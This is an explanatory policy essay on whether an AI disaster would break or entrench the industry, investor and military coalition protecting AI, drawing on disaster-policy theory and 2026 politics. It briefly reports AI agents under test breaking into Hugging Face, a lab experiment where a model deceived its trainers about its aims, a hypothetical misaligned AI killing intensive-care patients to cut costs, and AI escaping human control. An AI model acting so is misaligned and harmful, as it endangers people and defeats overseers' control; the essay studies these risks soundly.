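# Would an AI Disaster Break or Strengthen the Coalitions That Protect AI?

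## What protects AI from being withdrawn, and what a disaster could change

When a technology causes a disaster, governments have to decide whether people may keep using it. They have faced that decision over oil drilling, nuclear power and guns, and are beginning to face it over artificial intelligence. If an AI system did visible harm, such as knocking out a hospital network or emptying thousands of bank accounts, some officials would want it switched off. The company that built it would want to keep it running, as would its chip suppliers, its investors, the businesses that depend on it and quite possibly the armed forces. Some past disasters led governments to override the industry concerned, while others left the industry better protected than before.

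A small version of this contest began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September, Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions ahead of a planned Senate investigation and called its handling of the test "reckless". Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development. Representative Ted Lieu wanted federal law to require a "kill switch", though he was responding that week to the resignation of a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, who had warned of human extinction. OpenAI itself was lobbying Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, a much milder step than turning off its models.

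### Who wants AI kept running

A technology's protective coalition consists of the groups that act to keep it in use. The members of AI's coalition would all lose something if AI were withdrawn, but most never meet, and some are suing, undercutting or campaigning against one another.

AI developers stand to lose most directly if AI is withdrawn. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also build AI systems. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's filing to go public that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $567 million.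 The same filing lists $895.4 billion of commitments to pay for computing capacity, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A company in that position could not withstand a long halt, and whoever expects to receive those payments would also have a stake in avoiding one. Some partners also own part of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

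AI developers rely on the firms that make chips and run data centers. Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of five companies: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. The total, as much as $828 billion, approaches what the United States spends on defense in a year, though it covers all capital spending and some of it may not go to AI. Four of the five companies spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and several are borrowing or raising money to build data centers, which would earn nothing towards those debts if they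 stood idle.

AI's investors include venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, but also millions of people who never chose to invest in AI. Many ordinary savers have money in the S&P 500, the main index of large American firms, and a handful of technology companies make up an outsized share of it. On October 30, 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worry about AI spending. An official who proposed halting AI altogether would have to expect a much larger loss.

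Customers are harder to count. Campaign Legal Center puts American AI revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and notes that by some measures it has already passed $100 billion in 2026. Businesses are clearly paying for the technology, but revenue doesn't show how many of them could manage without it. Individual users are the least certain members of the coalition. They may rely on a chatbot every day and still dislike the industry behind it. In a Gallup poll that the Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed the building of AI data centers in their area. It is unknown whether such users would protest if the government took the chatbot away.

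The armed forces differ from other members of the coalition because they belong to the government that would have to order a halt. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's conference remarks that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal by September 2026, and that about half a million were using it nearly every day. The official said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher count from the same week, which is inconsistent with the official's, but both show very fast adoption. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal at the end of August (Quiroz-Gutierrez,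 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), and the department also plans to put the most capable models on its secret and top-secret networks. When people outside the Pentagon called for a slowdown in AI development, its top AI officer replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The officer, who has no shares to protect, was arguing that a halt would help foreign rivals.

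### What the industry spends on politics

AI companies and their backers prepared for the congressional elections of November 2026 on a scale that few industries have matched. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. By Campaign Legal Center's count, developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that conceal their donors. Recorded spending on congressional races was lower, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, of which cryptocurrency accounted for $170 million, leaving a similar figure of about $80 million for AI.

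The money came from two networks that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

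The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-authored a state AI safety law, was running for Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal records and gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. So about two-fifths of the industry's spending on primaries went to a contest between two parts of the industry. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

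The pro-AI networks grew cautious after the primaries. A week before the general election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers attributed this to the public's worsening opinion of AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

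Lobbying goes on between elections and costs much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the news division of POGO, a government watchdog. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending alone at $5.9 million. These are small sums for companies of this size. The five firms with the $828 billion of capital plans spend $7.5 million about every five minutes. The coalition's present budget is therefore a poor measure of its political strength, because a serious threat of a halt would give its members reason to spend many times more, and they have the means.

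Regulators have no such reserve. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, compares the two sides' resources. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act, and in 2023 the British government announced an AI safety institute with £100 million over two years. Most regulatory agencies cannot test the leading models on their own computers and depend on what developers choose to tell them.

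### Where its members part ways

How hard the coalition would fight depends on what the government tries to take away. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The Pentagon wanted AI but had no particular wish to defend Anthropic, with which it had already clashed over military uses of the company's models. It chose that moment to announce that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off those models, and said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026).

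Other coalition members probably reason in the same way. A developer gains customers when a competitor's model is withdrawn, and a chipmaker can sell the same chips to someone else. A business that already uses two suppliers can shift its work to the other one. But a halt to AI in general would leave all of them worse off, so they would probably resist it together.

The AI industry is also split over regulation, but supporting stricter rules does not commit a company to accept a shutdown of its own business. Anthropic supports stricter safeguards than Leading the Future does, and OpenAI told Congress in September that it favored mandatory requirements, and global standards even if they slowed progress. A developer can sincerely want audits and safety tests for the whole industry and still have to pay for $895.4 billion of computing.

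### Disasters, windows and the range of outcomes

A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare and harmful event, such as an oil rig explosion, that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time. AI safety researchers use the term warning shot for an event short of catastrophe that reveals a larger danger and could prompt action. Many focusing events are poor warning shots because they reveal little about what might come next. An alarming laboratory result may be a warning shot for the researchers who see it, but it isn't a focusing event if the public never hears of it.

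A policy window is a short period in which attention makes possible a change that was not possible before. Such changes usually fail at a veto point, a stage in lawmaking or review where one actor can stop a measure. In 2024, for example, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill that included a kill-switch requirement, and the governor vetoed it. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis concentrates authority in fewer hands, which lets officials bypass veto points, and that the window closes as attention moves on and interests become entrenched again. Theories of policy change explain why and how often this might happen, but the definitions alone don't establish whether a given disaster will open a window, or whether the technology's defenders or its critics will use it first.

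Governments have a range of possible responses, and only some of them defeat the coalition.

| Outcome | Example | What happens to the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Senators question a developer, and no rule follows | Neither breaks nor hardens |
| Reform that leaves the core alone | California's 2026 law under which independent bodies will assess the risks of new frontier models | Neither breaks nor hardens |
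| Product withdrawal | The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Usually neither; rivals may gain |
| Temporary halt | The US moratorium on deepwater drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill | Breaks only if the industry cannot soon end it |
| Lasting halt | Germany's closure of its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident | Breaks |
| Stronger protection than before | A law, passed after an AI disaster, that shields developers from lawsuits | Hardens |

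The coalition breaks when the government imposes a halt, or some other binding limit, that its members oppose and cannot soon reverse. A permanent legal cap on the capabilities of new models, enacted over developers' objections, would count even if existing models stayed in use, but even a useful audit requirement would not count if developers could build and sell as before. The coalition hardens when it emerges from the disaster with more support, legal protection or demand than it had before. Some cases will be hard to classify. For example, a disaster could ruin one developer and send its customers to the others, or a halt could end in a bargain that gives the industry more legal protection than it had at the start.

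### Why the answer matters for misaligned AI

The distinction matters most for misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. People who doubt that governments will act on this danger in advance may hope that a visible failure will make them act later. Wilkinson and colleagues come close to this view. They think rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the resources of private companies have made binding agreement on AI nearly impossible, and that it may take a crisis to change that. They do not wish for a crisis, but they urge governments to draft treaties and shutdown procedures beforehand so that they can use the opportunity if one comes. They also concede that past crises have quite often produced "governance of some kind", but have not reliably produced good governance.

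Having some form of governance may not be enough for misaligned AI. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, countries adopted international conventions on nuclear safety while most of the world's reactors kept running. That was a tolerable result for reactors, because their operators could find and correct the design faults. If a disaster showed that an AI system had been pursuing its own goals, and the cause was training methods that every developer uses, withdrawing that one product would leave the same fault in its competitors, which would meanwhile gain its customers.

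A disaster that strengthened the coalition protecting AI would do more damage than one that broke it. People who had waited for proof before acting would have it, but the systems would be harder to remove than before because they would have new legal protections and more users depending on them. The plan to learn from a first failure and correct course would not have worked.

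## How theories of policy change explain the effect of disasters

A disaster can get weeks of news coverage without changing any rules about the technology that caused it. Political scientists have tried for decades to explain why some disasters do change policy, and four theories recur in their work. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policies stay fixed for years and then change abruptly. John Kingdon describes how problems become attached to solutions, and Paul Sabatier describes long contests between rival coalitions. Thomas Birkland examines which disasters attract political attention.

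### How a protected policy comes undone

In Baumgartner and Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave thousands of others to small communities of specialists. When a single interest dominates one of these communities, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) call the result a policy monopoly in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. A monopoly needs an institution with authority over the issue. It also needs a favorable policy image, meaning that most people understand the issue in a way that makes them content to leave it to the specialists.

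American nuclear power once had both supportive institutions and a favorable public image. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted civilian reactors, a single joint committee of Congress oversaw it, and the public associated the technology with economic progress and technical skill. Anyone who wanted a change had to ask people who were committed to the existing policy. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback, because the system counteracts pressure for change as a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature.

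The monopoly broke down in stages. Opponents spread an image of nuclear power as dangerous and environmentally damaging. Politicians and agencies that had stayed out of the subject now felt entitled to a say in it, and opponents who failed in one institution could try another, such as a different committee, a court or a state government. Each newcomer attracted more attention, which brought in others (positive feedback). By the mid-1970s, several congressional committees shared responsibility for nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had replaced the old commission, with more of a duty to regulate reactors than to promote them. New institutions like this one remain after the public loses interest, so the change in policy lasts.

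Policy can change suddenly and substantially (a "punctuation") without a disaster. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues can't say which of the three was the main cause, because each reinforced the others. They compare the process to slowly dropping grains of sand on a pile, which can eventually cause a landslide.

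### Why the response is often older than the disaster

Kingdon based his theory on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, describes its three "streams" of problems, policies and politics, which mostly run separately. Officials notice problems because of a disaster or worsening statistics, such as a rising crime rate. Policies come from specialists, who may wait years before anyone wants them. Politics includes elections, the public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when someone can join a recognized problem to a ready-made policy while the politics are favorable. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They may be senators, officials or lobbyists, and they have to work fast because attention fades.

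The response to the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 shows how hurry can lead a government to adopt existing proposals before an official investigation has reported. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks, and according to Birkland, the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. The official commission of inquiry was created more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004, by which time the government had also opened a Department of Homeland Security. Congress did address the hijackers' methods, which were to carry weapons through airport checkpoints and enter cockpits whose doors didn't lock. But aviation specialists also used the opportunity to press for bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport staff, which they had long wanted.

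An AI disaster would probably set off a similar rush to adopt existing proposals. In the autumn of 2026 these included Sanders's planned bill to pause AI development, Lieu's kill switch proposal and the national safety rules that OpenAI favored. Congress might adopt one of these after a disaster even if the measure would have done nothing to prevent it. The industry could also use the window if it had a bill ready to limit developers' liability.

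Defenders of the existing policy may not need to pass a bill. The economist Anthony Downs argued that the public moves from "alarmed discovery" of a problem to realizing what it would cost to solve. Birkland infers that people who want change have to win while the public is alarmed, whereas their opponents can warn against hasty decisions and wait. Waiting would suit the AI industry because the costs of a halt would fall on so many investors and customers.

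### Why shocks change power more than minds

Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework covers longer periods, usually a decade or more. Officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who care about an issue form coalitions with others who share their beliefs. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) says an issue usually has two to four coalitions. Sabatier sorted members' beliefs by how firmly people hold them. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how far to trust markets. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one issue, such as the belief that nuclear power is worth its risks. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how often to inspect a reactor. People revise secondary beliefs fairly readily when the evidence goes against them, but they rarely give up the other two kinds.

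A disaster therefore seldom converts anyone who was already committed. After a reactor accident, supporters of nuclear power look for the fault in that particular plant, and opponents see proof of their predictions. But a disaster can shift public support, money, information and positions in government from one coalition to another. If the dominant coalition loses an election or its allies in an agency, its rivals can enact the policies they already wanted. The losers keep their beliefs and wait for a chance to reverse the decision. For this reason, a halt to AI would be fragile if it depended on one election result and left the industry with its money and most of its allies.

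The coalition that protects AI is looser than the ones Sabatier had in mind, because its members share an interest in the technology but no particular beliefs about it.

### Which disasters attract attention

Birkland calls a disaster a potential focusing event if it meets five conditions. It must be sudden, which rules out gradual harms such as the loss of jobs to automation. It must be rare, because people grow used to disasters that keep happening. It must do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, so a near miss can count. The harm must fall on a particular place or group of people. The public must learn of it at almost the same time as officials and lobbyists, who then have no chance to settle the matter quietly.

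AI incidents could easily fail some of these conditions. Kingdon observed that a plane crash attracts far more attention than car accidents that kill as many people in different places. AI fraud spread over millions of bank accounts would presumably also attract less attention than an equal loss in one place. A developer may also discover an incident inside its own systems well before the public hears of it, and have time to prepare its account. It is doubtful whether COVID-19 was a focusing event, because it lasted so long, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) tried to refine the concept for long crises in *During Disaster*.

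Birkland uses the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. In his own research, he looked for effects over the two years after an event. *After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that each led to a different kind of politics.

Earthquakes repeatedly changed policy in California. Nobody defends earthquakes, but local boosters had reason to play down the danger, and they denied it after the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and again after one in Santa Barbara in 1925. Denial was harder after the Long Beach earthquake damaged the Los Angeles area in 1933, and California passed a law that year requiring safer school buildings. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to state laws on fault zones and hospital safety. California even passed two laws in 1986 in response to an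 earthquake in Mexico City.

Hurricanes had much less effect. Birkland found only one, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as these earthquakes had. Congress set up a national earthquake program in 1977 but did not create an equivalent for wind damage until 2004. This is partly because there were fewer hurricane specialists than seismologists and earthquake engineers, who kept pressing for their proposals between disasters. Forecasts also let people escape a hurricane, which makes the next one less frightening.

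Another of Birkland's explanations is more relevant to AI. Engineers can make buildings safer in earthquakes without stopping people from using them, but protection against hurricanes depends more on limiting where people may build, which is unpopular. Like those limits, a halt to AI would take away something people want, whereas audits or better security would not.

### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

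In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. Television viewers saw oil-covered birds and sea mammals in what most of them considered untouched wilderness. Bills to regulate oil spill cleanup had been stuck in Congress for fourteen years, so legislators had a policy ready when the spill made the problem impossible to ignore.

Birkland examined who testified to congressional committees before and after the spill. Environmental groups appeared more often afterward and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil industry representatives appeared less often and talked about oil spills in general. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Lowry writes in notes on Birkland's account that earlier liability limits had been far too low and that the act gave oil companies and the federal government more responsibility for cleanup.

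In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. By all accounts nobody died, and there was no visible damage for cameras to film. The nuclear industry was much readier to testify about its accident than the oil industry was ten years later. It argued that the accident was a success because layers of backup systems had prevented a disaster, and it set up its own body to raise safety standards. Congress also had less left to change. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had been entrenched for years, and the federal government had already moved from promoting nuclear power to regulating it.

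Baumgartner and Jones judged American civilian nuclear power to be "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island that many people believe ended its growth. Orders for new plants had fallen by the early 1980s, and in 1983 a large operator in Washington state defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, but the accident at most made nuclear power harder to revive.

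Neither the oil spill nor the reactor failure broke a protective coalition. The spill is one of the best examples of a disaster changing the law, but the reform left the core of the industry alone, and tankers went on carrying Alaskan oil under stricter rules. The nuclear industry had already lost its political protection before the reactor failed.

AI politics in late 2026 looks more like nuclear politics in 1979 than oil politics in 1989, because AI's defenders are organized and the public has already heard both sides. An AI disaster whose damage was hard to see, such as a data theft, would strengthen the resemblance, but one with visible victims might not.

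### The mathematics of friction

Jones and Baumgartner (2005) also express their theory as a mathematical model in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*. In the model, government receives signals about problems and responds to them. Without friction, it would respond to every signal in proportion to its strength. Real governments have limited attention and many veto points, so they respond too little to weak signals, and whatever they leave unaddressed adds to the next signal.

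Let P be the pressure on the government, which is the new signal plus anything carried over from earlier periods. C is the threshold that P has to pass for a full response. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the response that gets through below the threshold, and β makes all responses larger or smaller. For a problem that is getting worse, the response R is:

R = βP, if P is greater than C

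R = λβP, if P is not greater than C

Suppose that C is 2.5, λ is 0.2 and β is 1, and that the problem sends a signal of 1 every year.

| Year | New signal | Carried over | Pressure (P) | Response (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.95 | 2.95 | 2.95 |

The government does six times as much in year 4 as in year 3, although nothing unusual has happened. Its total response over the four years is 4, the same as a government without friction would have produced, but nearly three-quarters of it comes in year 4.

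Now suppose a disaster sends a signal of 2. If it strikes in year 1, the pressure stays below the threshold and the response is only 0.4. If it strikes in year 4 in place of the ordinary signal, the pressure and the response both reach 3.95, making the response almost ten times as large. This is one way to understand the response to the Exxon Valdez spill, which came after fourteen years of unfinished legislation.

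When Jones and Baumgartner ran a million random signals through the model, any appreciable friction produced many tiny policy changes, few moderate ones and a surprising number of very large ones. A graph of these changes has a sharp peak and fat tails. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 of 100 government programs keep the same budget, one grows by 10% and one shrinks by 10%, the kurtosis is 50.

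In a simpler simulation, Jones and Baumgartner drew 10,000 signals from a normal distribution and cubed them, which reduces a signal of 0.5 to 0.125 and raises a signal of 3 to 27. Cubing represented officials who ignore small problems and overreact to large ones, and it raised the kurtosis from 3 to 36. They cubed the results again to represent the added friction of political institutions, and the kurtosis rose to 977.

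Real budgets have the same general shape. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, calculated a kurtosis of 66 for annual changes in 62 categories of the US federal budget. A few extreme values can distort kurtosis, so they also calculated L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to them. L-kurtosis is about 0.12 for a normal distribution, but it was 0.48 for the US budget categories and 0.43 for Danish central government spending.

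These figures are good evidence that policy moves in jumps, but weaker evidence that veto points cause the jumps. Baumgartner and colleagues expected scores to be higher where decisions are harder to make. Budgets did score higher, but American statutes scored 0.25, the same as presidential executive orders, which need only one signature. Friction also doesn't explain everything, since the simulated changes had a lower peak and thinner tails than changes in real budgets. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, studied the Belgian parliament and media in the 1990s and found that friction and cascades, in which attention attracts more attention, each contributed separately.

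*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) found that in most political systems, budget increases are more prone to large jumps than decreases. Baumgartner and colleagues think governments are slow to abandon a policy once they have built agencies and commitments around it, even if the original problem has eased. This reluctance could help preserve a strict limit on AI if a new agency enforced it, but it would equally help preserve a large government AI program. Budget data can't show how often disasters cause jumps in policy, or how often such jumps are bans.

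### Why the theories predict so little

Most disasters change what politicians talk about without changing the law. Researchers who have looked beyond the famous cases find that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, and that disasters rarely change even disaster policy. After two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools, among other things. Congress chose harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention, which were among the few measures it had both the power and the votes to adopt.

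The famous cases may also make disasters look more powerful than they are. Birkland concedes that scholars tend to study fields prone to disasters, and so may partly be choosing their cases by the result.

Forecasting with these theories is harder still. Baumgartner and colleagues write that they "cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations", and Birkland describes his own theory as one that explains events only after they have happened. An analyst can make almost any result fit afterwards by attributing a change in policy to a shift in the issue's image or an open window, and a lack of change to too much friction. Birkland still thinks that someone who knows the event and the people who work on the issue can make a reasonable guess about what will follow. Before an AI disaster, that person could find out which bills were ready and who was organized to fight them, but not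 how visible the harm would be.

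## The argument that an AI disaster would force a halt, and its premises

Some people who work on AI policy expect that a disaster would make the danger obvious and lead governments to overrule the industry. For a disaster to produce a halt that AI's protective coalition could not soon reverse, seven things would have to be true:

1. The public and officials notice the event and see it as sudden, severe and new.
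2. They blame AI and its developers.
3. Leaders have the will and the legal power to act quickly.
4. The measure they adopt outlasts the policy window.
5. Society can bear the loss of the technology.
6. The disaster increases support for restricting AI more than it increases support for AI itself.
7. The political process stays in human hands, meaning that AI systems do not steer the response.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If investigators blame a hospital's wiring rather than its AI, the hospital replaces the wiring. If leaders act quickly but their measure doesn't last, the halt is temporary. If the disaster makes people want more AI, the coalition that protects it grows stronger.

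An argument with seven premises can be weak even when each one looks likely. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all seven are true is 48%. At 80% each, it is 21%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and a very large disaster would probably raise several of them at once. There may also be more than one disaster. If three independent disasters each had a 21% chance of forcing a halt, the chance that at least one did would be about 51%. But the disasters would not be independent if people grew used to them.

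The fifth premise is easier to satisfy if the halt is narrow. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a ban on training new models above a set amount of computing power. People could keep using existing models, provided none was already catastrophically dangerous. Users would lose much less than under a general ban on AI, but investors who had paid for data centers expecting better models would still lose heavily.

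### The case for expecting a halt

Wilkinson and colleagues argue in detail in their Chatham House paper that a crisis could achieve what diplomacy has not. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes because everyone can see the harm of doing nothing. But this only works if officials present the incident as a shared threat and someone whose authority others accept takes charge. The institutions or legal procedures they need must already exist, and governments and companies must have enough common interest to keep the new rules once the emergency is over.

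The paper draws these conditions from three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments made the G20 the main forum for economic coordination and created the Financial Stability Board to oversee the system. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain improved its defenses, but little international regulation followed because no international body was responsible for it. COVID-19 killed far more people than either of these crises, yet it left few lasting arrangements for similar threats. Governments argued over where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate.

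Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that preparation matters more than the scale of the harm. As a precedent for drafting agreements in advance, they cite the limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, that countries agreed to at Kigali in 2016. American officials had a full draft ready years earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a warning shot convinces governments that worse is coming. The United States and China each fear that the other will race ahead, so they agree to restrict the size of new training runs.

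The historical cases suggest a response weaker than a halt. Governments rescued the banks and then regulated them, and hospitals went on using computers after WannaCry. Only the pandemic led governments to close whole industries, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat it as the failure among their three cases. An AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic, since its cause might be disputed and no established international body could take charge.

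Some campaigners for limits on AI think that leaders would react more strongly than such precedents suggest. Few legislators were in personal danger from oil spills or reactor accidents, so they could wait until public anger forced them to act. The campaigners argue that if leaders believed AI could kill everyone, including them, they would treat it as seriously as the prospect of war. They cite nuclear weapons, whose danger governments grasped early. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

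But the two governments couldn't agree on terms, and both built large arsenals. Leaders who fear for their lives may decide to build the dangerous technology before a rival does. For a disaster to force a halt, leaders would also have to believe that AI threatened them personally, which a disaster at a bank or hospital would not show. Leaders who did believe this would have reason to act before a disaster, which is partly why the campaigners make the argument.

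### Which disasters would turn people against AI

Other AI safety researchers want an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI, but doubt that a disaster would bring one about. They set eight tests for a warning shot:

- **Likely:** the event has a realistic chance of happening.
- **Timely:** it happens while a halt could still prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression on people.
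- **Sudden:** the harm arrives within a short time.
- **Unexpected:** it differs enough from what people had predicted to make them reconsider.
- **Attributed to AI:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Followed by backlash:** people turn against further AI development.
- **Matched by a response:** a workable policy already exists and has well-placed advocates.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would pass several of these tests. It is plausible, and the deaths would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It is less certain to pass the test of timing, because a government overwhelmed by illness might have no capacity for AI policy while developers carried on working. The larger difficulty is tracing the pandemic to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of it. A developer could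 search its records for the conversations involved, but it might not have kept them, and a careful user would have spread the work over several accounts. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because doctors and drug companies would be using it to fight the disease.

A cyberattack on essential services is even more likely, since hackers managed such attacks before capable AI agents existed. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the southeastern United States. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 people, but only for a few hours, and it made little impression abroad. Investigators could probably detect AI's role in such an attack, for example from the speed of the work. But experts have predicted attacks like these for years, so few people would be surprised, and AI companies would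 offer their products as the best defense. The skeptics concede that this offer would lose its appeal if the attacks kept succeeding.

The skeptics also consider three military or police uses of AI, and are doubtful about all of them.

| Event | What would make it persuasive | What would weaken its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic started with AI's help | Sudden, shocking deaths | Hard to trace to AI, which would also help fight the disease |
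| AI in military command | Commanders would see its power at first hand | Much of it is secret, adoption is gradual and the armed forces benefit |
| Armed robots used against people | Footage would be shocking | People have got used to each earlier step, and may blame the police or the manufacturer |
| AI-written software that makes drones far better | A sudden jump could alarm security officials | Officials may want more of it |
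| Cyberattack on essential services | It disrupts daily life, and investigators can often detect AI's role | People expect such attacks and may want AI for defense |

These are judgments about imagined events, and nobody can check them against a record. They also leave out the case of an AI system escaping human control, which would be easier to blame on AI than a terrorist's pandemic because no human attacker would share the blame.

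Even after an escape, people might not draw the right lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system far more capable than humans would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that served as a warning would therefore come almost entirely from weaker systems, and people might respond only to the danger from those systems. Competition could also cancel the effect of a warning. In the formal model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning shot alone does not slow an AI race.

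### Would people recognize a warning?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues against hoping for disasters. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) describes a hypothetical misaligned AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it has decided that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power outage, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation, and the next such event causes less alarm.

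Elmore thinks a warning works only if people already know what the event would mean, can recognize it quickly and know what to do next. ChatGPT was such a warning for her. She knew the debate about whether machines could master human language, so when she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she concluded that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime. Millions of other people used it without drawing that conclusion. Elmore left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US months later.

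She also describes warnings that experts failed to act on. By her account, AI safety researchers had agreed to call for a halt if a model deceived its trainers about its aims. When an experiment at Anthropic produced such behavior, they argued about whether it was what they had feared. This is good evidence that specialists can disagree about a warning they have spent years discussing. It is weaker evidence about how people would respond to mass deaths, because few people outside the field follow laboratory results.

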